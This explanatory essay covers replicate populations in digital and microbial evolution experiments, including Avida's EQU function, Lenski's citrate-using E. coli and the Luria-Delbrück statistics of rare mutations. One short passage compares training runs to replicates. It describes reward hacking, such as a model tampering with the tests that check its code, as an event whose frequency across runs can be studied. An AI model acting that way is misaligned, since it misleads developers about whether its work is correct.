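# Replicate populations in digital evolution and microbial experiments as models of rare innovation

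## What it means to count how many populations evolve something new

In experimental evolution, researchers keep populations of fast-breeding organisms, usually microbes, under controlled conditions and record how they change over hundreds or thousands of generations. Some researchers do the same with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for the energy to run. Many of these experiments use replicate populations, which start from the same ancestor and live under the same conditions, so any difference in outcome comes from chance and its consequences.

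Replicate populations sometimes differ in whether they evolve a qualitatively new ability, called a novelty. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports that 23 of 50 populations evolved a complex logic function called EQU ("equals") under identical conditions in Avida, a software platform for digital organisms. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve flasks of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which the species normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. The bacteria had passed 82,000 generations by 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

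A count like 23 of 50 gives an estimate of a probability. Let p be the chance that a population evolves the novelty, given this ancestor, environment, population size and amount of time. If k of n replicates evolve it, the natural estimate of p is k/n, which is 46% for EQU and about 8% for citrate. The citrate estimate is much less precise because it rests on one event in twelve flasks. A lone population that evolved EQU would not provide even a rough estimate. It would prove only that p is greater than zero, because even a complete record of its history could look the same whether p were nine in ten or one in a million.

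The estimate also applies only to the conditions of the experiment. With more time, a larger population or a different ancestor, p may be quite different, and the count does not show by how much.

### Where the differences come from

A mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material, which is DNA in a bacterium and a list of instructions in a digital organism. Most mutations arise from copying errors. Which mutations occur, and when, is effectively random, and most are harmful or have no effect.

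Natural selection is the process by which variants that survive and reproduce better in a given environment become more common. Biologists call a variant's expected reproductive success its fitness. Selection is the systematic part of evolution, because the same variants in the same environment tend to become more or less common in the same way each time.

Genetic drift is change in how common a variant is due to luck in which individuals survive and reproduce. It is strongest in small populations, but it matters in large ones too, because every new mutation begins in one individual. Lenski's laboratory transfers 1% of each *E. coli* population to fresh medium every day, so a useful mutation that exists in only one cell at that moment has a 1% chance of being transferred.

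A generation is one round of reproduction, which in a bacterial culture means one doubling. A lineage is a line of descent from ancestor to offspring. Bacteria and Avida's programs reproduce without sex, so each offspring inherits its parent's whole genome apart from new mutations. Mutations therefore accumulate along a lineage. The order in which they occur can matter, because the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are already present. Geneticists call this dependence epistasis.

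Mutation and drift therefore give replicate populations different histories even when everything else is equal. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) treat it as an open question whether those histories lead to meaningfully different outcomes. Biologists often picture the problem as an adaptive landscape, a map on which each point is a genotype (a particular genetic make-up) and height is fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If the landscape has one smooth peak, replicates that set off in different directions end up in the same place, but if it has many, early mutations can commit populations to different peaks, and some may get stuck on a low one. The picture is useful, but Blount and colleagues acknowledge that it can become circular, because most of what biologists know about the shape of landscapes comes from the outcomes that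 the landscape is supposed to explain.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The modern argument over whether evolution is repeatable goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to the distant past and letting it run again. Many animal groups vanished in the Cambrian period, and Gould thought that luck had largely decided which survived. *Pikaia*, the first known chordate, was among the survivors. Chordates include all vertebrates, so if *Pikaia* had died out, there might be no vertebrates. Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment.

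Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. He argues that the problems environments pose have few good solutions, and that selection repeatedly leads lineages to them. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points to the poisonous frogs of Madagascar, which closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics, and to flight, which arose at least twice among the dinosaurs related to birds. He accepts that the mutations behind the *E. coli* result, an apparent counterexample, were fortuitous. But most other microbes can already use citrate, as can some wild *E. coli* that carry plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome. He therefore considers the contingency in Lenski's experiment genuine but "of only parochial relevance".

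This reply changes the question. Citrate use may be very unlikely to evolve in a particular strain in a particular flask, but almost certain to evolve somewhere among all bacteria. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, make the general point that an outcome is contingent only relative to a given starting set-up, and that improbable outcomes become probable given enough chances. They recast Gould's thesis as a claim about frequency, that many outcomes would occur in very few of the possible histories of life. That makes it a claim about p, which is hard to test because only one history of life is available.

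Convergence in nature partly fills the gap, but it lacks a denominator. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, once among the extinct creodonts and once among South American marsupials. Blount and colleagues observe that biologists rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved such a trait. They add that it is just as easy to list creatures that evolved only once, such as the platypus, elephants and chameleons. Replicate populations are much smaller in scope than the history of life, but their denominators, 50 and 12, are known exactly. Powell and Mariscal regard the extent to which results from them apply to animals over geological time as limited or indeterminate.

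### Two senses of contingency

Gould described the replay in two ways that are not quite consistent. In one, the tape restarts from an identical point, while in the other, someone first alters an early event "ever so slightly". The philosopher Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, prefers the identical start because altering the past by hand leaves out how small differences arise. From an identical start, they arise by chance and can grow into large ones. Beatty treats Lenski's twelve populations as replays of this kind, run side by side.

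The two versions correspond to two senses of "contingency". One is chance among outcomes from the same start. The other, which is historical contingency in the strict sense, is the dependence of a later outcome on an earlier event that need not have happened. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) defines both precisely. Chance is present when more than one outcome has a probability above zero from a given starting point. Contingency is present when the probabilities differ between starting points or change with later conditions.

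Counting how many populations evolve an innovation from one starting point measures chance but not contingency, which is how much the outcome depends on a population's earlier history. In the case of EQU, which evolved in 46% of populations, every population may have had the same prospects throughout, with luck alone separating the 23 that evolved it from the 27 that didn't. Alternatively, half of all populations could happen to acquire an early mutation that raises their chance of evolving EQU to 90%, while those without it have a 2% chance. The overall probability would still be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 46%. Repeating the experiment with a thousand populations would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

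Evolution that depends on history can still be predictable, because if most populations take the same first step, a second step that depends on it can be common too. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, followed five populations of *E. coli* that received no fresh nutrients for six years. Excluding bacteria with abnormally high mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations fell in 265 stretches of DNA that had mutated in at least two populations and that together make up under 6% of the genome. For about a third of these stretches, mutations occurred together with mutations elsewhere more often than chance would explain, which suggests that one mutation had made the other more likely to evolve. These associations are statistical, so they are candidates for dependence on history rather than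 demonstrated cases.

### Three experimental designs

Blount and colleagues distinguish three designs for studying repeatability in the laboratory, and surveyed 51 studies that used one or more of them.

The most common design, with 35 studies, is the parallel replay experiment, in which identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions. Both headline counts come from this design. Replicates usually improve in similar ways, but they are less similar in particular traits than in overall fitness, and less similar still in their genes. In one exception, five replicate populations of algae grown at a raised level of carbon dioxide produced two very different responses.

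The second design restarts evolution from saved samples of different ages. Blount and colleagues call it an analytic replay experiment, though most biologists say replay experiment. It requires an archive, which is possible with microbes because many survive freezing; Lenski's laboratory stores a sample of each population every 500 generations. Researchers thaw samples from several points in a population's past, let many copies of each evolve again, and count how often the outcome recurs. If it recurs often from late samples and hardly ever from early ones, something that happened in between raised its probability, and researchers can start looking for the responsible mutation in that interval. This is the design that can distinguish between the two worlds of the EQU example.

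Only five of the surveyed studies used this approach. In one, Woods and colleagues asked why one lineage in a flask of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment had eventually displaced another whose early members were fitter. They restarted evolution from early clones of both lineages. The eventual winners won again because they were more likely to produce beneficial mutations of large effect. The team traced this advantage to epistasis between mutations at two places in the genome.

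Historical difference experiments, the third design, have two phases. Populations first acquire different histories, then all move to one new environment, where researchers test whether those histories still matter. Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose, founded three new populations from each, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. The populations differed widely in fitness on maltose at the start but very little at the end. Selection had largely erased the effect of history, at least on fitness. Other experiments of this type found effects that persisted, especially between strains that had been apart for longer.

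*Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) describes a loose variant of the design, in which 24 populations of *E. coli* evolved for 91 days, about 215 generations. Half started from a normal strain and half from a strain without *fimA*, a gene for the hair-like appendages the bacteria use to form films on surfaces. For each strain, six populations grew in well-mixed flasks and six in culture tubes, where a film at the surface gives access to oxygen.

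Lacking the gene was an advantage at first. The appendages are a burden to the cell, and the strain without them outcompeted the normal one in both kinds of vessel. In the tubes, however, the mean fitness of its descendants then rose to only 1.04 times that of their ancestor, compared with 1.29 to 1.40 times in the other three groups. None regained the ability to form films, although the *E. coli* genome contains eleven silent sets of genes for similar appendages. Patton and colleagues call the deletion an evolutionary dead end. That may be too strong a conclusion from six tubes and 215 generations, since if each tube had a one-in-ten chance of evolving a way out, all six would still fail to do so slightly more than half the time. The "history" here is also a single deletion that the researchers made themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that one early change can shift later prospects,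 but it gives no estimate of how often evolution would make that change unaided.

Experiments can also measure chance and contingency together by running several replicates from each of several starting points. Xie and colleagues did this with six related proteins, some of them reconstructions of ancestral forms, and four replicates of each. Under strong selection to change which other proteins they bind, all 24 replicates evolved the required binding. But of the 100 changes in protein sequence that became reasonably common, 73 appeared in only one replicate. So a count also depends on how finely the researcher defines the outcome, in this case by function or by sequence.

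### The same count in AI training

AI developers face a similar counting problem. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters step by step so that the model scores better on some measure, and a training run is one complete training from a given start. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds correspond to replicate populations. The parallel is nearly exact for Avida, because Lenski and colleagues started each population with a different random number. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model from which training can restart, much as evolution can restart from a frozen sample.

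In reinforcement learning, the measure is the reward a model receives for its actions. Reward hacking means learning an exploit, which is a strategy that earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model that should write working code may tamper with the tests that check the code. Suppose an exploit appears in two of twenty training runs. It may be a rare accident that could have happened in any run at any time. Or something earlier in those two runs may have made it likely, in which case restarting from their checkpoints could show when the odds changed.

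## Luria and Delbrück's parallel cultures and the arithmetic of rare events

The statistics of replicate populations owe much to a 1943 experiment on when mutations happen. If a bacteriologist adds a bacterial virus to a culture of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again because a few resistant cells survived and multiplied. Their descendants usually stay resistant, even after many generations without the virus.

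Bacteriologists disagreed about where the resistant cells came from. Some believed contact with the virus made a few cells resistant. Others thought resistant mutants already existed and the virus only revealed them by killing the other cells. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to recognise a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, avoided this problem by growing many small cultures separately. They started each culture with 50 to 500 bacteria, few enough that none was likely to be resistant already, and let it grow to a hundred million or more. They then spread all or part of each culture on a plate covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew. Each colony came from one resistant cell, so the number of colonies equals the number of resistant cells on the plate.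 The two hypotheses can predict the same average count, but they predict very different spreads around it.

### Why early mutations produce jackpots

If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of resistant cells per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events among many opportunities. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. If the mean is 25, the standard deviation is 5, and nearly every culture has between 10 and 40 resistant cells.

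Now suppose that resistance arises by random mutation while the culture is growing. A mutation during the last doubling leaves one resistant cell, a mutation one doubling earlier leaves two, and one seven doublings earlier leaves 128. Early mutations are rarer because there are fewer cells to mutate, but each leaves more descendants, so every doubling contributes equally to the mean number of resistant cells. Earlier doublings contribute more to the variance, which depends on the square of the number of descendants. The table assumes an average of half a mutation per culture in the last doubling.

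| When the mutation occurs | Mutations per culture | Resistant cells from each | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last doubling | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 doubling earlier | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 doublings earlier | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 7 doublings earlier | 1/256 | 128 | 1/2 | 64 |

Over 20 doublings the contributions add up to a mean of 10 and a variance of more than 500,000. Few experiments would show a variance that large, since most of it comes from mutations so early that they occur in perhaps one culture in a million. But a set of a hundred cultures will probably include one or two in which a fairly early mutation led to a huge count, and many with no resistant cells.

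Luria and Delbrück compared this to a fair slot machine. A short run of plays usually returns less than the player put in, but occasionally a jackpot returns far more. Biologists still call the cultures with huge counts jackpots. In his introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes Luria's recollection that the idea came to him at a faculty dance, while a colleague was feeding dimes into a slot machine.

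### The published counts

Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting method did not itself create large differences. They plated ten samples from a single culture, where both hypotheses predict a Poisson distribution. The counts ranged from 13 to 26, with a mean of 16.7 and a published variance of 15. (Recalculating the variance from the printed counts gives about 18, which doesn't affect the argument.) Counts from separate cultures varied far more.

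| Experiment | What was plated | Mean count | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 | 61 |
| 22 | 100 separate cultures | 10.12 | 6,270 | 620 |
| 23 | 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 | 225 |

In Experiment 16, 11 of the 20 cultures produced no colonies, and three produced 107, 64 and 35. In Experiment 23, 29 of the 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, the chance that a given culture has none is less than one in a trillion.

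A large variance shows that resistant cells come in groups, but it does not by itself show why. If some cultures had been in better condition than others, for example, induced resistance could also have produced unequal counts. Luria and Delbrück considered common descent the simplest explanation, and the shape of the distribution supports them in part. Lea and Coulson (1949), in *The Distribution of the Numbers of Mutants in Bacterial Populations*, later worked out the full distribution that random mutation should produce. Fitted to the share of cultures with no resistant bacteria in Experiment 23, it predicts 16 cultures with exactly one, and there were 17. The rest of the fit is worse, with about 24 cultures predicted to have two to five resistant bacteria, against 12 observed, and about two predicted to have more than fifty, against eleven.

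Luria and Delbrück noticed the excess of large counts and suggested that mutation might be more frequent in rapidly growing cells, which would favour early mutations. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, simulated the experiments and found that no model they tried could explain Experiment 23. They mention contamination as a possible cause and conclude that this experiment cannot rule out any of the hypotheses. That seems too cautious for pure induction, because the Poisson distribution it predicts fits badly whether or not the competing distribution fits well, although contamination would weaken the evidence.

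Their other, stronger objection is that Luria and Delbrück compared two pure hypotheses, but bacteria might acquire resistance in both ways. Some bacteria have a system, CRISPR, that stores pieces of viral DNA and uses them against later attacks. For Experiment 22, Holmes and colleagues found that pure induction explained the results very poorly, but pure mutation was only two to three times as probable as a mixture of the two. The data are therefore compatible with a small induced contribution but aren't evidence of one. The choice of bacterium may also have helped. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that another strain of *E. coli* might have produced results that were harder to interpret, given what biologists have since learned about bacterial defences.

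The test is easiest to interpret when exposure kills every cell that lacks the new trait. Foster warns in *Methods for Determining Spontaneous Mutation Rates* (2006) that if the other cells survive, as they may when researchers select for growth on a new food, mutants can also arise on the plate. The counts are then a mixture of a jackpot distribution and a Poisson distribution. Citrate is a food, so this complication affects attempts to measure how often *E. coli* mutates to use it.

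### What a mean across replicates hides

In Experiment 22 the mean was 10.12 colonies, but 57 of the 100 cultures had none and 95 had ten or fewer. One culture had more than 500. The published counts for the other 99 add up to between 159 and 263, so it must have supplied roughly three quarters or more of all 1,012 colonies. Without it, the mean would have been between 1.6 and 2.7. A hundred cultures with ten colonies each would also have a mean of ten, but would point to a different process.

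The mean is also a poor guide to what another experiment would find. Luria and Delbrück derived an approximate formula for the likely mean of C cultures. It leaves out mutations that occur so early that they are unlikely to appear in a set of that size. If a is the mutation rate and N is the final number of cells per culture, the likely mean is aN × ln(CaN). With aN held at 1, that is 2.3 for ten cultures and 4.6 for a hundred. Adding cultures raises the typical mean because a larger set is more likely to include a jackpot.

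Luria and Delbrück nevertheless used this formula to estimate mutation rates, and obtained 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for Experiment 23. Solving the equation again gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. Foster considers all methods based on the mean number of mutants invalid.

### The zero-class estimate

Luria and Delbrück's other method uses only the share of cultures with no resistant bacteria, the zero class. It relies on the number of mutations per culture following a Poisson distribution, which it does because mutations are rare and independent. The number of mutants is much more uneven, since a jackpot culture may contain hundreds that all descend from one mutation.

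If cultures undergo m mutations on average, the Poisson probability of none is

P₀ = e^(−m), so m = −ln(P₀).

Dividing by N, the number of cells per culture, gives the mutation rate:

rate = −ln(P₀)/N.

In Experiment 23, P₀ was 29/87, or one third, so m = 1.10. With 2.4 × 10⁸ cells per culture, the rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one mutation for every 220 million cells. Luria and Delbrück give 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ for a unit of time about 1.4 divisions long, which they convert to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per division. The estimate from the mean is four to five times higher because large families of mutants inflate it. The zero-class method avoids this problem because it counts a culture with 400 mutants the same as a culture with one.

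Experiment 22 provides a check. Luria and Delbrück plated only a quarter of each culture, so some of the 57 apparently empty cultures probably contained mutants that they missed. Foster gives the proper correction, which is to multiply m by (z − 1)/(z ln z), where z is the fraction plated. Multiplying by four would overcorrect, because a quarter of a culture with a large family of mutants will almost certainly include some of them. The correction raises m from −ln(0.57) = 0.56 to 1.22. With 2.8 × 10⁸ cells per culture, the rate is 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, within about 6% of the figure from Experiment 23.

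The method works best when about 30% of cultures are empty, and Foster recommends it only when 10% to 70% are. Outside that range, a difference of a few cultures in the smaller group changes the estimate too much. The method also underestimates the rate if mutants grow poorly or take several generations to show the new trait, because some cultures that contain mutants then look empty.

Counting the zero class requires only a yes or no from each culture, so the method suits novelties that a population either has or lacks. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* describes a modern version in which researchers mix bacteria and virus in 90 small wells and count how many stay clear. The same calculation works for Avida, where EQU failed to evolve in 27 of 50 populations. If origins occur independently and at the same constant rate in every population,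 m = −ln(27/50) = 0.62 origins per population.

That last condition excludes historical contingency. Suppose half the populations have no chance of evolving a novelty, while the other half average two origins each. The true average is one, but the expected share of populations with no origins is (1 + e^(−2))/2, or 57%, from which the formula gives an average of 0.57. The zero-class estimate can therefore be far too low when earlier events have made some populations more likely than others to evolve the novelty.

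### When nothing happens

If none of n replicates evolves a novelty, the natural estimate of its probability p is zero, but a small p could easily produce the same result. The chance of no event in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, and advised using it for n above 30. For 50 populations, the rule gives an upper limit of 6% and the exact formula gives 5.8%. For twelve, the rule gives 25% and the exact formula gives 22%.

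So a novelty that never appears in twelve flasks could still have a one-in-five chance of appearing in any one flask. The upper limit becomes useful when there are many trials, as when each cell counts as one. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found no mutant able to grow on citrate among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestral strain, which puts the upper limit at about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell.

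### How much a count can pin down

When the event occurs in some replicates, an exact binomial interval gives the range of probabilities compatible with the count. The lower limit is the p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the p at which a count at least as low as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time.

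For citrate, which evolved in one population of twelve, the lower limit solves 1 − (1 − p)^12 = 0.025, which gives 0.2%, and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^12 + 12p(1 − p)^11 = 0.025, which gives 38%. For EQU, which evolved in 23 of 50, the limits are 32% and 61%. The upper limit is about twice the lower one for EQU and about 180 times the lower one for citrate. The citrate count is compatible with an outcome that occurs in one flask in 500 and with one that occurs in more than a third of flasks.

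These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the replicates are independent, that each starts with the same overall probability of producing the outcome, and that the researcher chose the outcome before seeing the results. EQU meets the last condition because the designers of the Avida experiment rewarded it from the beginning. If researchers watch twelve flasks for anything remarkable and then compute an interval for whatever turned up, the interval will tend to overstate how likely that outcome was. Many other outcomes could have caught their attention, and they compute no interval for the ones that never happened.

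### How many replicates it takes to see a rare event

If an event occurs independently in each replicate with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replicates is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that chance at least 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. For small p this is close to 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for n.

| Probability per replicate | Chance of at least one event in 12 | Chance of at least one event in 50 | Replicates for a 95% chance |
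|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |

An experiment with twelve populations will therefore miss most novelties that have a 1% chance of evolving in each. Even if each population had exactly a one in twelve chance of evolving citrate use, there would be a 35% chance that none would evolve it in a second set of twelve flasks under the same conditions. Such a failure would be weak evidence that the first result was a fluke.

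Seeing an event once also doesn't show whether it happens the same way each time. At p = 5%, a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice requires 93 replicates, compared with 59 for seeing it at least once. The same arithmetic applies to AI training runs, where each additional replicate means training another model.

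## Avida: 23 of 50 populations evolved the EQU function

Replicate populations are much easier to run when the organisms are computer programs. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Avida can record an organism's entire ancestry, mutation by mutation. Lenski and colleagues used it to study the origin of complex features, which work only when many parts act together. Darwin argued that such features evolve through many intermediate forms, some of which had a different function. In nature most of these intermediates are extinct, so biologists can rarely check the whole sequence.

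### How Avida works

An organism in Avida is a short program with its own virtual processor. Its genome is a circular sequence of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The processor executes them in order unless an instruction makes it jump elsewhere. The ancestor in the 2003 experiments had 50 instructions. Fifteen let it replicate, and the other 35 were copies of a filler instruction that had no effect. The ancestor could not perform any logic function.

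An organism reproduces by copying its genome one instruction at a time and then dividing. Each copied instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one. Each copied genome has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For the ancestor, these rates produce an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring. Occasionally a genome divides unevenly, which deletes or duplicates a stretch of instructions.

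Every population began as 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor, which filled its grid. Each offspring replaces the organism in a randomly chosen cell, either its parent's or one of the eight around it. Programs that copy themselves quickly therefore displace slower ones. A mutation's effect on fitness depends on how the altered program runs, rather than on a value assigned in advance.

Avida measures time in updates, during each of which an organism executes 30 instructions on average. The runs lasted 100,000 updates, which is 15,873 generations at the ancestor's speed of 189 instructions per offspring. Populations in the same environment differed only in their random number seeds.

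### What the organisms compute and what it earns them

Executing an instruction costs one unit of energy. Organisms receive energy in proportion to the length of their genomes, and they receive more if they perform logic functions on strings of 32 bits (zeros and ones). A logic function works through the strings one position at a time. NAND ("not and") gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU gives 1 where the inputs match and 0 where they differ. With strings of four bits, the results are:

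| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| A | 0011 |
| B | 0101 |
| A NAND B | 1110 |
| A EQU B | 1001 |

An organism earns the reward only if all 32 bits of its output are correct. A random string would match about once in four billion attempts.

Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic, so organisms have to build every other function out of it. EQU needs at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *Supplementary Information*, give a hand-written EQU program of 19 instructions, which seems to be the shortest possible. Fourteen of the instructions read the inputs, move intermediate results around and output the answer. The other five are the nand operations, which work like this on the strings above:

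| Operation | What it combines | Result | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | B and the result of operation 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 3 | A and the result of operation 1 | 1101 | OR_N with the inputs swapped |
| 4 | the results of operations 2 and 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | the result of operation 4 with itself | 1001 | EQU |

An organism can also earn a reward for outputting one of the intermediate results. There are nine rewarded functions in total, and the reward for each is 2 raised to the smallest number of nand operations it requires.

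| Function | Gives 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Multiplies energy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the single input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | at least one input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
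| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

Rewards for different functions multiply, but an organism earns each one only once in its life. An organism that performs all nine functions receives 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much energy as one of the same length that performs none. The ancestor needs more than one mutation to perform even the simplest function.

### Three reward schemes

Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward and kept all other conditions the same.

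| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 | 34% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The middle row combines 36 schemes with ten populations each. Eight of the schemes left out the reward for one simpler function, and 28 left out the rewards for two. If leaving out rewards made no difference, a drop at least as large as the one from 46% to 34% would occur in about 8% of such experiments (P = 0.0764). The team describes the 34% share as only slightly lower, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from an increase of 3 percentage points to a decrease of 26, so leaving out the rewards may have had a large effect.

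At least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 schemes, so no single reward or pair of rewards was essential. Ten populations per scheme are too few to tell which omissions made EQU least likely to evolve. The functions themselves may still have been necessary, since organisms could perform an unrewarded function, for example as a by-product of another.

When only EQU earned a reward, none of the 50 populations evolved it. The probability of so large a difference from 23 of 50 arising by chance is less than one in 200 million. These populations had more opportunities to find EQU, because their smaller genomes and shorter generations let them test an average of 21.5 million different genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

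According to the team, EQU did not evolve because, without the other rewards, selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which organisms could build it. The smaller genomes may also have contributed, since they leave fewer spare instructions to build with. Even so, EQU evolving in 0 of 50 populations is compatible with a probability of up to 5.8% per run.

### One lineage from the ancestor to EQU

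For one of the 23 successful populations, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genotype at the end of the run. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent by at least one mutation. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The share of beneficial steps is larger than among mutations in general because this lineage outcompeted the others.

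Lenski and colleagues list every step up to the origin of EQU. These are some of the largest changes:

| Step | Update | What changed | Fitness relative to parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1,118 | gained NAND | 2.01 |
| 42 | 3,939 | gained AND_N | 8.00 |
| 56 | 7,565 | gained NOR, lost AND | 4.00 |
| 63 | 9,582 | copied itself less efficiently | 0.32 |
| 64 | 9,590 | recovered its efficiency | 3.19 |
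| 100 | 22,404 | regained AND | 2.90 |
| 110 | 27,437 | lost NAND | 0.49 |
| 111 | 27,450 | gained EQU, lost AND | 8.00 |

Thirteen steps produced a function that the parent lacked, and in six of these the organism also lost a simpler function. Fitness can still rise despite such a loss. At step 111, the organism lost a factor of 4 for AND but gained a factor of 32 for EQU, so its fitness rose eightfold. The lineage never performed XOR before EQU, although the hand-written program computes XOR immediately before its last nand operation.

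Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%. A slightly harmful mutation can spread by hitchhiking, in which a beneficial mutation soon arises in the same genome and carries it along. Step 110 is harder to explain this way because it halved fitness. It changed one instruction and destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but one of them produced the mutation that gave rise to EQU 13 updates later.

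To test whether EQU needed the mutation from step 110 or whether a useless mutation had just been extraordinarily lucky, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism could no longer perform the function. A mutation that halved fitness when it arose was therefore essential once the next one was present, a strong case of epistasis. Together the two steps made the organism about four times as fit as it had been at step 109.

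The team also replaced each instruction in the first EQU organism, in turn, with one that does nothing. Of its 60 instructions, 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, 26 of them before any member of the lineage performed EQU. A single mutation then added the last one and completed the function.

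EQU then survived for the rest of the run because organisms that lost it reproduced much more slowly. The lineage went through another 233 steps, 39 of them harmful, and performed all nine functions from step 306 on.

### How a harmful step can be the way forward

Five of the 23 successful lineages had a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed these five mutations, EQU disappeared in three cases, including the case study. At least three of the 23 lineages therefore needed a harmful mutation to evolve EQU. The true number may be higher, because the test covered only the last step before EQU and other lineages may have needed earlier harmful mutations. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) later compared ordinary populations with populations in which the researchers disallowed harmful mutations.

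Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *The erratic path towards complexity*, found the result less surprising than it first appears. Suppose that a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ per organism per generation and reduces fitness by a fraction s. Its descendants last about 1/s generations before selection removes them. If a second mutation, which arises at rate μ₂, would turn the combination into an advantage, successful pairs arise at a rate of roughly

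μ₁μ₂/s.

In Avida, the chance that a given instruction changes into one particular alternative is 0.0025/25, or one in 10,000 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, a given pair of mutations arises about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per organism per generation. With 3,600 organisms and 15,873 generations, the pair should arise about once per run, as long as the rest of the genome remains suitable. Many different pairs might work, so at least one should arise in some populations.

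Bacteria mutate far less often than Avida's organisms. If both mutations arose at the rate that Luria and Delbrück found for virus resistance, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per division, and the first halved fitness, a culture of a hundred million cells would produce the pair about once in 500 million generations. Barton and Zuidema therefore think that routes through a harmful mutation are unlikely in most real organisms, although they give some biological examples. In ribosomal RNA, where pairs of bases hold the molecule in shape, a change in one base is harmful until its partner changes to match. The frequency of harmful steps in the EQU experiment therefore depends heavily on Avida's high mutation rate and is not a good estimate for bacteria.

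### Twenty-three different routes

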